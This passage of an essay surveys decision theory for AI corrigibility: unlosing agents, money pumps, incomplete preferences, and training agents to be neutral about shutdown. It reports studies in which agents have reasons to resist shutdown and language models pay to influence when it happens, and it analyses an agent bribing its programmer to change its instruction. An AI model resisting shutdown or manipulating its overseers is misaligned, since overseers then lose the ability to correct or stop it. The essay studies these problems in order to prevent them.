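2. Among the options that remain, it picks the one that conflicts least with its rough preferences, for example the one that requires the least repair to them.
3. It revises its rough preferences to match the choice, and discards the functions that would have chosen differently.

The first step always leaves at least one option. For any function that is still compatible, some option is best, and the function stays compatible if the agent takes that option. At least one compatible function therefore always exists, and the agent's behaviour so far is always exactly what a maximiser of any remaining function would have done.

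In the proof, a function is "compatible" with the agent's choices only if it rates each chosen option strictly above the alternatives. Otherwise, a function that rates everything equally would be compatible with any choice. If a remaining function rates two new options equally, a tiny change to it breaks the tie and still keeps the earlier choices rated above their alternatives, at least when there are finitely many outcomes.

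Suppose the agent prefers chocolate cake to lemon, lemon to carrot, and carrot to chocolate. It takes chocolate over lemon, and later lemon over carrot. Every utility function compatible with those choices ranks chocolate above carrot, so the agent has to take chocolate when offered the two.

Further choices fix the sizes of the gaps between utilities. Suppose carrot has utility 0 and chocolate has utility 1, so that lemon lies in between. If the agent takes a lemon cake over an even chance of chocolate or carrot, lemon must be worth more than 0.5. If it turns down lemon for a 3/4 chance of chocolate and a 1/4 chance of carrot, lemon must be worth less than 0.75. Ten choices that each halve the range leave it less than a thousandth wide. In the post that started the 2014 exchange, Armstrong claimed that the agent looks more like an expected utility maximiser as it faces more, and more varied,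 choices. He described a full maximiser as an unlosing agent that has already faced every possible choice between lotteries.

Armstrong saw no need for the agent to arrive at a single utility function. If it knows that two outcomes are impossible, it has no reason to develop a preference between them. He did want designers to exclude silly utility functions at the start, such as one that assigns positive value to losing money to people called Rob at a particular second on alternate Wednesdays. The whole design depends on this exclusion, because if the functions can depend on the time of each choice, every series of choices is compatible with some function, and the first step never rules anything out.

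### The cost of repairing a cycle late

AlexMennen objected that the agent's dispositions still run in a circle before it has chosen anything. A commenter called Unnamed showed how this could cost it money even though it never goes all the way round. Suppose the agent would pay at least $1 for each of its three preferences among the cakes. It might face any of these arrangements:

- It gets one of the three cakes at random.
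- It gets a cake at random, then has two chances to pay $1 and swap its cake for the one it prefers to it.
- It pays $2 and gets a cake at random.

In the arrangement with swaps, the agent pays both times. If it starts with chocolate, it swaps to carrot and then to lemon, and it follows the same pattern if it starts with either of the other cakes. It ends up $2 poorer with each cake still equally likely, as if it had paid the $2 outright. Under its procedure, it can't make a third swap, because that would return it to the cake it started with.

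An expected utility maximiser can only gain from the chance to swap. For example, if one values chocolate cake at $4, lemon at $2 and carrot at nothing, a random cake is worth $2 to it on average, so it breaks even on average if it pays $2 for one and can't swap. If each swap costs $1, it keeps chocolate, pays $1 to exchange lemon for chocolate, and pays $2 to get from carrot to chocolate in two swaps. This raises the average value of a random cake to (4 + 3 + 2) / 3 = $3.

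Armstrong pointed out that the unlosing agent would choose the free random cake over the one that costs $2 if offered that choice directly. Its cycle of preferences could break in three places, and each of the three resulting rankings favours the free cake. He concluded that some ways of breaking a cycle are better than others, and that the example is a good argument for breaking cycles early. An agent that drops its preference for carrot over chocolate before the draw would use the swaps as the maximiser does.

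But the agent's own preferences don't determine which preference in the cycle to drop. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, considers an AI with circular preferences that builds a successor without them. If the successor prefers chocolate to carrot, it will sometimes pay to get chocolate instead of carrot. The original AI prefers carrot, so it thinks the successor is paying for a worse outcome. Any repair overrules one of the agent's preferences, so the agent can regard the repair itself as a loss. A value-loading agent can do better than choosing a repair at random, because its programmer can tell it which preference to give up.

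### What the design adds to value loading

Wei Dai doubted that an agent should aim for consistency. He argued that an agent has to find the right utility function and maximise it to win, and that consistency will follow. In his view, an agent that puts consistency with its past choices first only avoids looking as if it has lost. Armstrong replied that nobody yet knows the right function, and that until somebody finds it, an agent can still make decisions and make itself unexploitable.

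Wei Dai then asked how this could fit with coherent extrapolated volition, roughly a plan for an AI to do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. He argued that the unlosing procedure and the extrapolation would each end with a utility function, and that the two would match only by coincidence. He also saw no reason why an agent already following the unlosing procedure would hand over control to the extrapolation. Armstrong answered that people would have to make many decisions before they could extrapolate anything, such as how to extract a person's preferences and what to do when those preferences conflict, so the result of extrapolation would depend on such decisions too. An unlosing agent could make some of them, which might help if people are better at saying how to settle such questions than at settling them.

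Armstrong claimed that an unlosing agent had an advantage over an updateless value loader because its values needn't start out as explicit utility functions. Wei Dai had also asked for a proof of concept, but Armstrong didn't supply a design. His existence proof doesn't provide one either, since its agent has to keep track of a set of utility functions. He acknowledged that building the agent that way would go against the spirit of the idea.

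He also conceded that a value-loading agent that had to be strictly unlosing might lock in some of its early decisions, and said he was more interested in a "mainly unlosing" one. For example, suppose the agent takes a chocolate cake over a lemon cake on Monday, with no instruction and no preference. If the outcomes are just cakes, every remaining utility function ranks chocolate above lemon, and the agent can't obey when the programmer says "lemon" on Tuesday.

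The lock-in is milder if the outcomes include the instruction. Suppose the agent orders a chocolate cake on Monday although the programmer is 90% likely to say "lemon". The combined utility function fits this choice only if 0.1·a1 is greater than 0.9·a2, where a1 is the scale for "chocolate" and a2 the scale for "lemon". The agent can still obey either instruction, but the right cake after "chocolate" must now count for more than nine times as much as the right cake after "lemon". Otherwise, the designers would have had to choose the relative weight themselves. An agent that breaks its cycles early, as Armstrong recommended, commits itself in this way before it has heard much from its programmer.

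### Preferences with gaps

An agent that keeps its preferences incomplete needs some way other than a single utility function to rank lotteries. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways of having no preference between two options: indifference and a preferential gap. If an agent is indifferent between a chocolate cake and a lemon cake, adding a cherry to the chocolate cake is enough to make it prefer that one. If it has a preferential gap between them, it may still have no preference after the cherry is added. An agent with such a gap has incomplete preferences.

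A set of utility functions can describe such an agent. It finds one lottery at least as good as another only if every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility. Suppose the set contains two functions, u and v:

| Option | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate cake | 1 | 0 |
| Chocolate cake with a cherry | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Lemon cake | 0 | 1 |
| Marble cake | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Coin toss between chocolate and lemon | 0.5 | 0.5 |

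This agent has just two preferences among the five options. It prefers the chocolate cake with a cherry to the one without, and it prefers the coin toss to the marble cake. The second preference is surprising, because the agent doesn't prefer either of the cakes in the coin toss to the marble cake.

In 1962 Robert Aumann showed that, without the completeness axiom and under suitable conditions, a single function still agrees with every preference the agent has. But that function also ranks pairs that the agent leaves unranked. For example, the average of u and v puts the chocolate cake with a cherry above the lemon cake. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a continuity condition, some set of functions represents them exactly, without ranking any pair that the agent leaves unranked.

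A set of utility functions suits an agent waiting for an instruction. Before the programmer speaks, the set contains u and v. If the programmer says "chocolate", the agent removes v. Armstrong's agent also keeps a set of functions, but it discards some whenever it makes a choice. An agent with gaps in its preferences can choose the lemon cake without discarding any.

### Does some theorem force the agent to close its gaps?

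AlexMennen told Armstrong that an agent needs completeness to make sense as an agent. Many writers on AI safety have made the related claim that "coherence theorems" show that agents will pursue dominated strategies unless they maximise expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley reviewed the theorems people cite and found none that proves an agent without a single utility function is liable to pursue dominated strategies. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and the related theorems by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey don't refer to dominated strategies. Cox's theorem and the Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are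 complete and transitive.

The strongest argument for completeness is therefore a money pump. Suppose the agent in the table has a chocolate cake with a cherry. Somebody offers to swap it for a lemon cake, and then to swap that for a chocolate cake without a cherry. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it may accept both and end up with a worse cake than it started with.

Thornley answers that the agent doesn't have to accept both. It can follow a rule never to choose an option it finds worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up the cake with the cherry, it may keep the lemon cake but may not take the plain chocolate one.

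The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own choices. Suppose the agent turns down X to choose later between B and C. It would do so only if at least one of them was no worse than X. The rule would cause trouble only if it forbade B and left only C, while the agent preferred B to C. But the rule forbids B only if B is worse than X. C would then be worse than X too, because it is worse than B, so the agent wouldn't have turned X down. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops the case for such agents formally.

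Thornley's agent and Armstrong's both let past choices restrict later ones, but only Armstrong's has to become a maximiser. Once Armstrong's agent has taken a lemon cake over a chocolate cake with a cherry, it must always do so. Thornley's agent can take the lemon cake today and the chocolate cake tomorrow, so it avoids this lock-in as long as it remembers what it has turned down.

One commenter objected to the claim that there are no coherence theorems by proving one. Suppose an agent can say how much it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and no round trip makes it pay a positive total. If it would pay to move from the first world to the second and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to move from the third back to the first. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it only rules out cycles, which an agent with gaps in its preferences needn't have.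 The commenter agreed with him about what the theorems assume, and said that others had already criticised completeness, the assumption that an agent has preferences about everything. They still disagreed about whether people who left completeness out of their summaries had made a serious mistake.

Bales also rejects the argument that advanced AI must behave like an expected utility maximiser, but he focuses on continuity rather than completeness. Nobody has given an exploitation argument for continuity. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid any chance, however small, of some terrible outcome, which may be unwise but isn't a guaranteed loss. In a footnote, Bales says he suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness works when the aim is to model an AI's behaviour, although he doesn't develop the point.

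Bales also doubts that AI systems will be fully immune to exploitation. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet they survive in competitive markets. An exploiter has to know about the flaw and have something suitable to trade. A perfect maximiser is just as vulnerable to fraud and to people with better information. Bales thinks the drawbacks of full immunity probably outweigh its benefits, and suggests that AI systems might come close to maximising expected utility only in the situations they are likely to meet. Armstrong had made a similar suggestion when he questioned whether the axioms should cover decisions the agent never faces.

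### Training agents not to care how long they run

Thornley is interested in gaps because of the problem of shutting AI systems down. Soares and colleagues, and later Thornley, proved that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often have a reason to cause or prevent their own shutdown. One of those conditions is having complete preferences, so Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. Such an agent may prefer three coins to two if it runs for eight steps either way, but it has no preference between a run of eight steps and a run of four.

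Thornley and colleagues tested this with simple agents in small simulated grids. In their main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin it can reach in a short run is worth 2, and the best in a long run is worth 3. They say the agent prefers one option if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

The training reward makes variety pay. The agent plays 64 runs in a row and can't tell which one it is in. In run number i, collecting a coin of value c earns it

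λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here N is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected at this length. The constant λ was 0.9. If the agent's first two runs were both long, the formula multiplies its reward for a third long run by 0.9, and its reward for a short one by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Since the agent can't keep count of its earlier runs, its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can.

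The researchers trained ten agents with this reward and ten with an ordinary one, for 131,072 runs each. They scored each agent on usefulness, the average share it collected of what was available at the length it chose, and on neutrality, defined as

−Σ over lengths l of p(l) × log2 p(l).

With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

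| | Ordinary reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 0.199 | 0.995 |
| Usefulness | 0.936 | 0.900 |

The ordinary agents' neutrality is about what an agent would score by choosing one length 97% of the time. In another grid, the researchers didn't divide by m and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. With the new reward, neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, so the reward tolerates some imbalance between the coins' values. However, an agent can score 0.5 while choosing one length 89% of the time.

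These results don't yet show a single agent with a gap. That would take one agent that prefers a long run with a coin worth 2 to a long run with a coin worth 1, and chooses at random between each of those and the same short run. Together, the agents made all of these choices, but the researchers trained a separate agent for each grid. The random choices also come from maximising a single function. If we treat a whole series of 64 runs as one outcome, the ideal policy maximises expected total reward. The gap appears only when we treat each run as a separate outcome.

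Thornley and colleagues argue that random choice doesn't mean the agent would toss a coin over whether to resist shutdown, because real options are rarely certain to lead to one length of run. Resisting might give a 99% chance of a long run, and allowing shutdown a 1% chance. They expect capable agents to meet a further condition: an agent with no preference between some lotteries will prefer not to give something up to shift probability from one to another. Similarly, somebody who likes all the flavours on an ice-cream wheel equally won't bribe the server to bias the spin. An agent that did give something up would have a dominated policy, because it could have made the same shift for nothing by changing the choices it makes at random. If resisting shutdown always means giving something up, an agent that meets this condition won't resist.

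*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The networks scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than conventionally trained ones, depending on the training algorithm. The paper also tested the language models in a situation unlike their training, where they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened.

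| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

An agent that fully met the condition would never pay, so the training carried over only in part.

David Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that there is no limit to how much performance an agent can lose by being neutral. A neutral agent presses the button half the time even if the longer run would let it collect a thousand times as many coins. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss, because it compares what the agent collects only with what it could have collected in a run of the length it chose. In the main example, a neutral agent collects coins worth 2.5 on average, and one that always presses the button collects 3. Thornley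 and colleagues chose the usefulness score because rewarding the total collected would train the agent to prefer longer runs.

### No preference between "cake" and "death"

If we replace the length of the run with the programmer's instruction, we get an agent that has preferences only between outcomes with the same instruction. When the instruction is "cake", it prefers two cakes to one, and when the instruction is "death", it prefers three deaths to two. It has no preference between one cake after "cake" and three deaths after "death", and it would still have none if the one cake became two.

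Suppose the programmer is 90% likely to say "cake", and a bribe that lowers utility by 0.1 under either function would make "death" 90% likely. Under the combined utility function, leaving the programmer alone has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 and bribing has 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 = 2.7, so the combined agent pays the bribe. An agent that meets Thornley's condition doesn't pay it, because the bribe leaves the agent worse off after either instruction and otherwise changes only how likely each instruction is. This agent needs no compensation, and nobody has to calculate what it could have achieved under the other instruction.

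A set of utility functions isn't enough to produce this behaviour. The designers could take the combined function with every possible pair of constants b1 and b2. Some of those functions rank bribing above not bribing and others rank it below, so the agent has no preference and might bribe at random. To make it refuse, every function in the set would have to rank even the cheapest bribe, in either direction, below not bribing. Each would then have to give one cake after "cake" exactly the same utility as three deaths after "death", and the possibility of a second cake would break that tie. An agent that always refuses therefore has neither a single utility function nor a set of them in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's sense. It violates their continuity condition, because its preference against the bribe doesn't become indifference as the cost shrinks to zero.

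The condition also doesn't cover influence the agent can have without giving anything up. If the agent could change the instruction that easily, it might do so at random. If the microphone broke, the agent wouldn't give anything up to have it repaired.

Thorstad's objection is weaker here. A longer run may be worth more to the people using the agent, but they have no reason to want it to favour whichever instruction is easier to carry out. They do want it to prepare, though. Suppose the programmer is 90% likely to say "lemon" and the agent has to order a cake today. A lemon cake is better if the programmer does say "lemon" and worse if not. Unless the designers also give the agent an exchange rate between the two cases, it has no preference and may order chocolate. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* avoids this problem in the shutdown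 case by requiring that preferences about the work and preferences about shutdown don't depend on each other. The cake-or-death agent can't meet that requirement, because the instruction is supposed to change what it prefers to do.

The same difficulty arises when the programmer says nothing. If the agent has no preference between outcomes where the programmer has spoken and those where the programmer hasn't, it won't give up any utility to ask for an instruction. The value learner with the corrected rule would give up as much as 0.5 units to ask. To restore that behaviour, the designers have to let the agent compare being told with not being told, while still leaving it unable to compare "cake" with "death". With u1 and u2 on their original scales, asking is worth 1 if the answer is "cake" and 3 if it is "death", and not asking is worth 1.5. An agent that could compare each answer with silence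 would rank "death" above silence and silence above "cake", so by transitivity it would prefer to be told "death".
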